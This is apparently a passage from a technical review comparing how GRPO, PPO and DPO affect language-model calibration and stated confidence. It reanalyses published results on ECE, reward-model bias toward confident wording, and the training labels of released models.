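In their experiments, a model predicts the probability, from 1% to 99%, that an uncertain event will happen. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the true probability is 70%, an answer of 70% earns −0.61 on average, 90% earns −0.76 and 99% earns −1.39. A model that maximizes this reward is therefore calibrated. The model writes its probability as a number, so their results are closer to a measure of stated confidence than to the label probabilities that Xie and colleagues measured.

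Bereket and Leskovec first trained a minimal model that chooses one of 99 probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. They then used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. They tested PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt.

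| Algorithm | Synthetic data: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at about 75% on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments. On the synthetic data, the GRPO model answered with the highest available probability for every category above 50% and the lowest for every category below 50%. Clipping, which PPO and GRPO both use, had almost no effect on calibration. GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 and PPO's at 0.008 or less across several clipping settings.

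The difference comes from one step in GRPO. For response $i$ in a group with rewards $\mathbf{r}$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{r})+\epsilon}$$

where $\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{r})$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Consider an event with a true probability of 70% and a group of two answers, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, 90% earns slightly more than 70%. If it doesn't, 90% earns much less. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the gap between them, so dividing by it turns both the small gain and the large loss into 1.

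| Advantage of answering 90% | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| After the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training makes the answer 90% less likely, as it should. With the division, training makes it more likely. For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive the approximation

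$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A(\hat p)]\approx\frac{p\,\bigl(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\bigr)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon}+\frac{(1-p)\,\bigl(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\bigr)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here $p$ is the true probability, $\hat p$ is the model's answer, and $r(\hat p,1)$ and $r(\hat p,0)$ are its rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average rewards in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations. As the model's answers rise above 50%, $\sigma_0$ exceeds $\sigma_1$. Dividing by the standard deviations then shrinks the penalty for being wrong more than the reward for being right, which pushes the answers higher still. The same bias appears in their calculations with a squared-error reward.

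Bereket and Leskovec measured the ECE of 0.292 late in training. They evaluated GRPO at the same step as the other algorithms to see where it converged, although its reward on validation data had begun to fall early on. Stopping at the best validation reward would probably have produced a better-calibrated model.

PPO's good calibration in these experiments depends on the logarithmic reward. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes PPO toward certainty, just as it does GRPO. In the example with 70 "yes" answers in 100 questions, a model that always answers "yes" earns 0.70 on average, while one that answers "yes" 70% of the time earns 0.58. On a two-option question, the spread of rewards in a group is the same whichever option is right, so dividing by it changes the size of GRPO's updates but not their average direction. The bias that Bereket and Leskovec identified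 therefore can't explain why Xie and colleagues' GRPO model was overconfident on BoolQ. PPO without a strong KL penalty could also have produced that overconfidence.

A reward model trained on human preferences usually gives each response a fixed score, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies all the differences within a group by the same factor. The advantages therefore don't reflect how large the differences were. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce virtually the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The KL penalty does not shrink with the reward gap, so a trivial preference can outweigh it in GRPO, whereas PPO would balance the small reward difference against the penalty. This is a reason to expect GRPO to sharpen a model more than PPO when the reward model scores responses almost equally, but Bereket and Leskovec did not train on human preferences. They also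 point out that Dr. GRPO, a variant, already omits the division for a different reason, so a result for GRPO may not apply to every algorithm in the GRPO family.

### DPO, PPO and distance from the reference model

An earlier comparison included PPO itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalized DPO to penalties other than the usual KL divergence and called the result f-DPO, after the f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. They argue that a model that stays closer to a well-calibrated reference model will stay better calibrated. For the KL divergence, their theorem states

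$$\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_2)\le\mathbb{E}_x\left[2\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_2}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)}\right]$$

with $\theta_1$ as the trained model and $\theta_2$ as the reference model.

The bound is very loose. ECE can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the KL divergence reaches 0.125 on every prompt. It guarantees a rise of no more than 0.1 only if the divergence stays below about 0.001. In the earlier four-option example, training at $\beta=1$ raised the first option's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The KL divergence was 0.11, so the bound allowed ECE to rise by 0.94, but it rose by 0.23.

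The proof has a more serious gap. It compares the model's probabilities with the true probabilities on each question separately, while ECE averages over all questions that receive the same confidence. Suppose every question has two options and one fixed right answer, and the reference model gives both options 0.5. It is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If training raises the probability of every right answer to 0.501, the model is right every time but its confidence is only 0.501, so ECE rises to 0.499. The KL divergence is only 0.000002, and at that divergence the theorem limits the rise to 0.004. The theorem therefore holds for the error on individual questions but not for ECE as researchers usually measure it. Such large rises may be rare in practice, but distance from the reference model is still not a reliable substitute for measuring calibration.

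Wang and colleagues measured ECE for f-DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They converted the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses into two probabilities and tested how well these predicted the human choice. ECE rose during training, but it rose less with higher values of $\beta$ (0.1, 0.3 and 0.9). This supports the idea that a stronger penalty protects calibration. However, the correct answer in this test is the response that a person preferred, so the result doesn't show how confident the model was in true and false statements.

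Wang and colleagues measured ECE for f-DPO but not for the PPO baselines, which they compared with f-DPO on other measures. In one experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews. Although PPO trained with the same sentiment classifier that supplied the final scores, the f-DPO models earned more reward at a given distance from the reference model. In another, GPT-4 rated f-DPO's responses to open-ended questions as comparable to PPO's or better. Wang and colleagues present the smaller distance from the reference model as a benefit for calibration, but that link depends on the theorem. Their experiments don't establish that DPO harms calibration less than PPO does.

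*TUR-DPO* (2026) introduces a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs, and compares its calibration with that of DPO and PPO-based RLHF at different levels of confidence. Because the confidence scores come from a verifier's probabilities and a judge's signals rather than the trained model's own token probabilities, the comparison measures how well outside checkers can assess each model's answers. It doesn't show whether DPO or PPO made the model itself overconfident.

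### The step from SFT to DPO

Parikh and colleagues measured the DPO step alone as a baseline for CATTO, their calibration method. They trained Qwen3 4B with SFT, then with DPO, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The training responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. In each DPO pair, the chosen response reached the correct answer and the rejected response reached a wrong one. At test time the model reasoned before answering, and its confidence was the probability it assigned to the final label.

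In one set of runs, they trained and tested the models on the same dataset. In the other, they trained on MMLU and tested on the remaining datasets. Besides CommonsenseQA, the test sets are Reward Bench 2 (choosing the best of four responses), SNLI and ANLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and TLDR (choosing the better of two summaries). ECE is in percentage points.

| Training data | Test set | ECE after SFT | ECE after DPO | Change | Spread over seeds (SFT, DPO) |
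|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | Reward Bench 2 | 21.68 | 19.41 | −2.27 | 9.11, 5.73 |
| | SNLI | 25.19 | 26.74 | +1.55 | 6.11, 4.94 |
| | ANLI | 24.66 | 24.72 | +0.06 | 5.77, 5.45 |
| | TLDR | 28.10 | 28.51 | +0.41 | 1.47, 4.47 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 25.84 | 25.86 | +0.02 | 3.67, 3.44 |
| MMLU | Reward Bench 2 | 39.83 | 40.60 | +0.77 | 0.69, 9.36 |
| | SNLI | 18.48 | 17.67 | −0.81 | 12.52, 10.82 |
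| | ANLI | 17.38 | 23.25 | +5.87 | 13.06, 11.07 |
| | TLDR | 33.51 | 35.06 | +1.55 | 11.08, 17.36 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 19.87 | 23.11 | +3.24 | 0.08, 18.24 |

Parikh and colleagues say DPO made calibration worse on most benchmarks. In the runs that trained and tested on the same dataset, ECE rose on four of the five datasets, but two of those rises were below 0.1 points, and the average change over all five was −0.05. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on average, so mean confidence probably rose by a similar amount.

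The reported spread makes even the larger changes uncertain. The paper's main text describes the spread figures as standard deviations, but the appendix labels them as variances. If they are variances and the runs are independent, the change on Reward Bench 2 is about 1.3 times its standard error, and the changes on the other four datasets are smaller relative to theirs. If they are standard deviations, the evidence is weaker. The difference matters most for ANLI after training on MMLU, the largest change in the table. The rise of 5.87 points is 2.7 times its standard error if the figures are variances, and less than one standard error if they are standard deviations.

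Small test sets add to the noise. Each run used 500 test questions, or 187 for Reward Bench 2, divided into 20 bins. A bin with only a few answers can show a large gap between confidence and accuracy by chance, which raises ECE. On SNLI, the DPO model's accuracy was 75.36%. A model with that accuracy and full confidence in every answer would have an ECE of 24.64 points. The reported ECE was 26.74, so some bins must have been underconfident.

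The results after training on MMLU are also hard to interpret. The SFT model's accuracy was 10.69% on Reward Bench 2, where guessing would give 25%, and 24.70% on TLDR, where guessing would give 50%. DPO raised these scores only to 16.31% and 27.70%. Models that score this far below chance may be failing at the answer format or following a misleading pattern, so their ECE is weak evidence of how DPO affects confidence in knowledge.

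The DPO baseline trained for six epochs on another model's responses, which should have made these runs a fairly severe test of the squeezing effect. But SFT had already taught the model to write like DeepSeek-R1, so it probably gave the rejected responses a higher probability than it would normally give another model's text. Parikh and colleagues also tried two learning rates for DPO and kept the one with the lower ECE on validation data, which would tend to hide damage from the more harmful rate. They left online methods such as RLHF to future work.

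The SFT models in this experiment were already badly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, ECE after SFT was 0.258, compared with 0.014 for Xie and colleagues' SFT model, although both started from 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. Xie and colleagues trained the model to give the label directly, while Parikh and colleagues measured the label's probability after the model had written out its reasoning. The two experiments also used different bins and training data, but the gap is far larger than any change that DPO caused in either one. Reasoning before confidence is measured may therefore affect ECE more than whether the last training step was SFT or DPO, so a comparison of DPO with PPO would have to have both models reason first or neither.

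## Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues measured stated confidence before and after PPO and DPO. Each model answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 10, its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of its response.

On CommonsenseQA, the released SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Tulu-2-7B gave confidence scores across a wide range, while Llama-3-8B after PPO and Tulu-2-7B after DPO gave mostly high ones. The same shift appeared on five other question sets. Stated confidence therefore rose after both methods, but the two pairs come from different model families, so comparing them can't establish which method raises it more. The higher scores are also justified if the answers have become more accurate.

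### Does PPO make stated scores less reliable?

Leng and colleagues then ran PPO themselves on SFT versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested the models on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, SciQ (science exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Object Counting and a set of professional exams from MMLU. Each model answered every question both directly, giving only the answer and the score, and with chain of thought, writing an explanation first.

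One study concludes that PPO degrades calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUROC than SFT, but its results for Llama-3-8B with direct answers are more mixed.

| Test set | ECE | Accuracy | ECE + accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 → 0.884 | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.983 → 0.994 | 0.518 → 0.502 |
| SciQ | 0.093 → 0.068 | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.966 → 0.979 | 0.607 → 0.651 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 → 0.173 | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.926 → 0.937 | 0.589 → 0.582 |
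| TruthfulQA | 0.461 → 0.425 | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.873 → 0.890 | 0.551 → 0.544 |
| Object Counting | 0.505 → 0.508 | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.988 → 0.999 | 0.521 → 0.499 |
| Professional exams | 0.431 → 0.408 | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.911 → 0.912 | 0.518 → 0.494 |

ECE fell on four of the six sets, and the fourth column helps to explain why. The paper does not report mean confidence, but for a model that is overconfident in every bin, mean confidence equals ECE plus accuracy. If some bins are underconfident, the sum exceeds mean confidence by twice their contribution to ECE, so it is an upper limit.

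On SciQ that limit rose from about 0.97 to 0.98, while accuracy rose by nearly 4 percentage points. The model probably became slightly more confident, but its accuracy rose more, and ECE fell. TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA show the same pattern. On GSM8K accuracy fell, so it did not offset the extra confidence. The model stated nearly full confidence on these problems, even though it got almost nine in ten wrong when it had to answer immediately.

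With chain of thought, ECE fell on five of the six sets. It fell most on GSM8K, from 0.437 to 0.257, because PPO raised accuracy there from 55% to 74%.

There are 24 comparisons between PPO and SFT, covering two models, two ways of answering and six test sets. ECE rose in 11 of them. The sum of ECE and accuracy rose in all 24, by about 0.01 on average. Chance variation in accuracy largely cancels out in this sum, which may be why it is much steadier than ECE. Most likely, PPO made the models write slightly higher confidence scores in all the comparisons, and the change in accuracy determined whether ECE rose or fell.

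AUROC fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B, it fell on five of the six sets with direct answers but rose on five of the six with chain of thought. ECE rose while AUROC fell in only nine comparisons, seven of them for Mistral-7B. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.68 for both models, before and after PPO. Even the SFT models' confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, so PPO could not make that separation much worse.

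An earlier result conflicts with the paper's conclusion. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a 2023 study found that numerical stated confidence was better calibrated after RLHF, but token probabilities were less well calibrated.

### PPO and DPO from the same Mistral model

Leng and colleagues report DPO and PPO results in separate tables and never compare them. But the SFT rows for Mistral-7B are identical in both tables, so its SFT, PPO and DPO versions can be compared.

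| Test set | ECE: SFT | PPO | DPO | AUROC: SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answers** | | | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.8628 | 0.8675 | 0.8704 | 0.5747 | 0.5830 | 0.5916 |
| SciQ | 0.0952 | 0.0973 | 0.0845 | 0.5877 | 0.5497 | 0.5810 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1634 | 0.1772 | 0.1770 | 0.5600 | 0.5594 | 0.5744 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3307 | 0.3335 | 0.2912 | 0.5755 | 0.5567 | 0.5725 |
| Object Counting | 0.5083 | 0.5008 | 0.5149 | 0.4989 | 0.5000 | 0.5010 |
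| Professional exams | 0.4134 | 0.4303 | 0.4321 | 0.5018 | 0.4889 | 0.4967 |
| **Chain of thought** | | | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.4124 | 0.4146 | 0.4184 | 0.5277 | 0.5228 | 0.5253 |
| SciQ | 0.1124 | 0.1126 | 0.0940 | 0.6238 | 0.5794 | 0.5837 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1908 | 0.1867 | 0.1849 | 0.6205 | 0.6238 | 0.6145 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3657 | 0.3677 | 0.3251 | 0.6067 | 0.5911 | 0.6290 |
| Object Counting | 0.4862 | 0.4599 | 0.4581 | 0.5072 | 0.4991 | 0.5003 |
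| Professional exams | 0.4863 | 0.4783 | 0.4950 | 0.5369 | 0.5275 | 0.5314 |

The averages over the six sets are very close.

| | Direct: SFT | PPO | DPO | Chain of thought: SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.337 | 0.329 |
| Accuracy | 55.2% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 63.9% |
| ECE + accuracy | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
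| AUROC | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.557 | 0.564 |

DPO has a lower average ECE than PPO, but only because of TruthfulQA. Without that set, the averages are 0.415 for PPO and 0.416 for DPO with direct answers, and 0.330 for both with chain of thought. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, the DPO model's ECE is about 0.042 lower and its accuracy is 3.6 points higher, which accounts for most of the ECE difference. With chain of thought, higher accuracy accounts for the whole difference.

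The DPO model had a higher AUROC than the PPO model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gap is small, averaging 0.013 with direct answers and 0.007 with chain of thought. The 12 comparisons are also not independent, because they involve the same two models and each question appears twice. The models sampled their answers at random, at a temperature of 1.0. On a set of 1,000 questions, accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, and AUROC on SciQ depends on only about 110 wrong answers.

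The comparison is only partly controlled. Nous Research, a separate developer, trained the DPO model on other preference data, while Leng and colleagues trained the PPO model with a reward model fitted to 80,000 public preference pairs. They also used conservative PPO settings, with a learning rate a fifth of the one they used for Llama-3-8B and a KL coefficient five times as high. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the PPO and DPO models scored almost the same, at 7.84 and 7.83, against 7.65 for the SFT model. On the harder Arena-Hard, the DPO model improved more, scoring 13.4 against 10.5 for the PPO model and 9.2 for the SFT model. DPO's smaller increase in stated confidence therefore doesn't seem to result simply from weaker training.

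Both methods also had little room to raise confidence. The SFT model's sum of ECE and accuracy was already 0.947 with direct answers. For the DPO model on Object Counting with chain of thought, the sum was 1.0011. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so some of that model's bins must have been underconfident, and such small differences in the sum mean little.

The paper also tests DPO on a Llama-3-8B model that started from a different, weaker SFT model. With direct answers, DPO raised the sum of ECE and accuracy by 0.034, about three times as much as PPO did in the other Llama model. Accuracy alone rose by 5.9 points, so ECE fell from 0.523 to 0.498. With chain of thought, ECE fell from 0.453 to 0.348. The Mistral models, which share a starting point, suggest that PPO inflates stated scores more than DPO does. The direct answers from the Llama models suggest the reverse, but those models had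 different starting points.

### How a reward model can teach high scores

None of the prompts in the standard PPO runs asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to evaluate during training. Leng and colleagues ran PPO again with the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. If a model wrote 10 after every answer, its ECE and accuracy would sum to 1.000 and its AUROC would be 0.500. For Llama-3-8B with direct answers, the average sum was 0.952 after standard PPO and 0.997 after PPO with score requests. Average AUROC fell from 0.545 to 0.506, and average ECE rose from 0.411 to 0.459. On Object Counting, the model trained with score requests had a sum of exactly 1.000 and an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

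Only the prompts changed, so this is stronger evidence than the comparison between SFT and standard PPO that reward training can inflate stated confidence. The effect was much smaller in Mistral-7B, with its gentler settings, where the sum rose from 0.958 to 0.966.

The proposed cause is that reward models give higher rewards to responses with high scores attached. To test this, Leng and colleagues used nearly 3,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, under four conditions:

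- The reward model compared the original chosen and rejected responses.
- The chosen response carried a low score (0 to 3) and the rejected one a high score (7 to 10).
- The reward model compared two copies of the chosen response, one with a high score and one with a low score.
- It did the same with two copies of the rejected response.

In the last three conditions, the prompt began with an instruction to give a confidence score. An appendix reports the same tests without that instruction. The table shows results for ArmoRM, an explicit reward model of the kind PPO uses, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, whose implicit reward served as the reward score. The percentages exclude ties.

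| Result | ArmoRM, with instruction | Without | Tulu-2-DPO, with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair: chosen response wins | 92% | 92% | 75% | 75% |
| Reversed scores: rejected response wins | 59% | 11% | 36% | 31% |
| Two copies of chosen response: high score wins | 97% | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| Two copies of rejected response: high score wins | 87% | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of bias, because a high confidence score after a good response can deserve a higher reward. ArmoRM gave the higher reward to the high confidence score after 87% of rejected responses with the instruction, but after only 53% without it. Tulu-2-DPO's preference for high scores was weaker than ArmoRM's with the instruction, and it hardly depended on the instruction or the quality of the response. Whether the explicit or the implicit reward is more biased therefore depends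 on the prompt. Some rejected responses are correct but less helpful, so a high score after them may be appropriate.

All 15 models in the paper favoured high scores when the prompt contained the instruction. Without the instruction, one chat model, stablelm-2-12b-chat, favoured low scores about 60% of the time. The reward model used in the Llama PPO runs favoured the high score after 94% of rejected responses with the instruction and 87% without it. This is consistent with the collapse towards 10.

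For the DPO model, the test measures something more direct than a reward. When two copies of a response $y$ differ only in a high score $h$ or a low score $l$, the probability of the response itself cancels out of the implicit rewards:

$$s_\theta(x,yh)-s_\theta(x,yl)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x,y)}{\pi_\theta(l\mid x,y)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l\mid x,y)}\right]$$

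The difference is positive exactly when DPO has raised the odds of the high score over the low one. The 59% in the table thus means that DPO moved the model towards the high score after 59% of rejected responses and away from it after 41%. The counts show the direction of each change but not its size.

Both kinds of reward share the bias, so it may come from the preference data. In the DPO model, it could also come from a general sharpening of the reference model's output distribution, which would make likely scores even more likely relative to unlikely ones. For example, if the reference model is 50 times as likely to give a score of 9 as a score of 2, multiplying the logits by 1.1 raises that ratio to about 74, even if the preference data contain no sign that people like confident answers.

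### What annotators reject

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure". The datasets included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

| | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
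| Contain a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) and strengtheners (expressions of certainty) were both more common in rejected responses. Annotators did not favor expressions of certainty, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues had expected. They were biased against expressions of uncertainty and liked plain statements best. But plain statements already sound certain to readers. In a separate experiment with trivia questions, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with a strengthener. Training that only removed hedges would therefore still make a model sound more confident.

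The bias in the data is slight. Among responses with a weakener, 53% were rejected, in data with equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses. The bias may also be partly reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues had chat models add strengtheners or weakeners to multiple-choice answers, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with weakeners. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would then also reject hedged answers more often.

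A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for those with weakeners. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain statements and those with weakeners corresponds to a 99.7% preference for the plain statement. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the questions were artificial and the datasets are not, but they suggest that a reward model can turn a mild preference among annotators into a nearly uniform one.

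Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones, varying the wording but not the answer. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also attached low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label earned the most reward. A useful reward model would give high confidence the most reward mainly on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The rank correlation between the highest-scoring confidence label and the model's ability to pick out the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the worst.

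These results show that newer reward models are still biased against hedging, but Fein and colleagues did not study annotators or measure how much of the bias a language model learns in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing long answers removes hedges and pushes training further towards confident wording. It does not directly test whether the trained model relies more on stated confidence.

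Zhou and colleagues expect the problem to remain under any method that trains on such preferences, including DPO. That is plausible, since DPO uses the same pairs, but they didn't test a DPO model. In the GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. *MetaFaith* (2025) measured how faithfully a model's wording reflects its internal uncertainty, including before and after DPO. When the prompt did not ask for uncertainty, Tulu3-8B averaged 0.40 over ten datasets both before and after DPO. Its score fell from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU and rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on SciQ. This measure ignores whether answers are right, so it can't show whether calibration changed.

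The link between hedged wording and numerical scores is also an inference. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain neither prompts that ask for confidence scores nor responses that give them. A reward model that favours "Confidence: 9" must therefore have generalized from other text, perhaps because a low score resembles a hedge.

### High scores before preference training

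Preference training can't be the only source of high confidence scores, because the SFT models already gave them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* suggests that models' stated percentages partly reflect how often each number appears in pretraining data, where some numbers are far more common than others. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated scores in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is right. Changing the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. The paper raises post-training as a possible cause, but it did not compare the components before and after preference training.

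Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training examples that influence the confidence scores models state. For each question, they retrieved examples that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the request for a confidence score. They then compared gradients to estimate which group had more influence on the score. In OLMo2-13B, the question examples had more influence 0.78 times as often as the confidence examples did, while in the smaller OLMo2-7B the ratio was 1.42. They also tested checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and found that post-training shifted this ratio in opposite directions in different models.

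A model's initial confidence scores also affect how PPO and DPO work. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), three models gave confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses before any training on confidence, and their wrong answers also mostly had high scores. PPO learns only from scores the model writes, so such a model would rarely be trained on a low score that gets a higher reward, even if the reward is unbiased. Developers who use DPO can put any score into the preference pairs, but ordinary preference data contain almost no confidence scores.

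## Released models labelled by training method

Many developers release models that have already had preference training, so researchers can compare calibration without training anything themselves. Xiao and colleagues tested four such models before trying to repair their calibration. They label three as DPO models and the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as an RLHF model. Their first test set mixes 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The second has 2,000 harder school science questions from ARC-Challenge. The table gives ECE for the chosen option, calculated with 10 and 14 bins.

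| Model and label | Mixed set: accuracy | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 14 bins | ARC: accuracy | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 14 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B, DPO | 62.3% | 0.1953 | 0.1861 | 78.1% | 0.1212 | 0.1188 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 62.1% | 0.1555 | 0.1370 | 66.4% | 0.1325 | 0.0914 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 63.3% | 0.2010 | 0.1979 | 75.7% | 0.1318 | 0.1346 |
| Vicuna-7B, RLHF | 43.4% | 0.1422 | 0.1418 | 52.3% | 0.0852 | 0.0888 |

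With ten bins, the one model labelled RLHF has the lowest ECE on both sets, but its lead over OLMo 2 is fragile. With 14 bins, OLMo 2 has the lower ECE on the mixed set and nearly ties with Vicuna on ARC. The ten-bin gap of 0.013 on the mixed set is also small for a test of this size, since accuracy on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

The gaps to Tulu and Mistral are larger, and Vicuna's low accuracy doesn't explain them. A model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. On the mixed set, that would be 0.57 for Vicuna and 0.37 or 0.38 for the others, so Vicuna had more room for overconfidence, yet its ECE was lower. The sum of ECE and accuracy, which is an upper limit on mean confidence, is 0.58 for Vicuna and between 0.78 and 0.83 for the other three.

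Vicuna was less confident, but the training method is only one of several possible reasons. The four models come from four different base models, and base models can differ in calibration before any post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.097 for the Mistral-7B base model and 0.018 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model on factual questions. The post-training data also differ, and Xiao and colleagues gave the Llama-family models an extra system prompt.

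Xiao and colleagues say they deliberately picked models with poor calibration because they wanted a hard test for their repair method. That is sensible for testing a repair, but it makes the sample useless for estimating how often DPO or RLHF damages calibration.

Overconfidence also occurs in models without a DPO label. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of models from four families on MMLU. The post-trained versions, whose training included SFT, RLHF and DPO, were consistently overconfident.

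### Checking the labels

The RLHF label on Vicuna is doubtful. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues describe Vicuna-7B-v1.5 as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. That is a description of SFT, with no mention of preference pairs, a reward model or reinforcement learning. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, repeats the RLHF label. If the appendix describes Vicuna's training in full, the comparison contains no RLHF model.

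The appendix calls the Tulu model "LLaMA-3.1-Tulu-8B-DPO", but links to a checkpoint without the DPO suffix, which suggests the final Tulu 3 model. According to the developers' report, *Tulu 3* (2024), the final models were made by training the best DPO models further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the response supplies the reward. The links for OLMo 2 and Mistral do lead to DPO checkpoints.

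| Model | Label | Training that the descriptions and links indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | SFT |

So the model with the least overconfidence probably had no preference training, and one of the two with the most probably had reinforcement learning as well as DPO. The link may be a mistake, and the test may have used the DPO checkpoint. The same uncertainty affects Xiao and colleagues' plot of Tulu's ECE from the pretrained model through SFT to "DPO". If the DPO point comes from the linked model, the change from SFT to "DPO" combines the effects of DPO and reinforcement learning.

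Xiao and colleagues left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it showed "decent calibration performance" and they found it unclear which training stage the release represented. Meta offers both a base model and an Instruct model under that name. Good calibration would be expected of the base model. If they tested the Instruct model, however, they excluded a post-trained model partly because it was well calibrated, and if Meta trained that model with DPO, it would be a counterexample to the idea that DPO always ruins calibration.

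Huang and colleagues tested both versions on 22,267 open-ended factual questions from the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA. ECE was 0.018 for the base model and 0.262 for the Instruct model. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 45.6%, which accounts for roughly 0.10 of the rise in ECE. These results don't show which version Xiao and colleagues tested, because a model can be overconfident when it writes out an answer and still be well calibrated in the probabilities it assigns to four answer letters.

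### Tulu 3 after each stage

Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. These checkpoints share a base model, so comparing them avoids the most obvious flaw in comparing Vicuna with Mistral.

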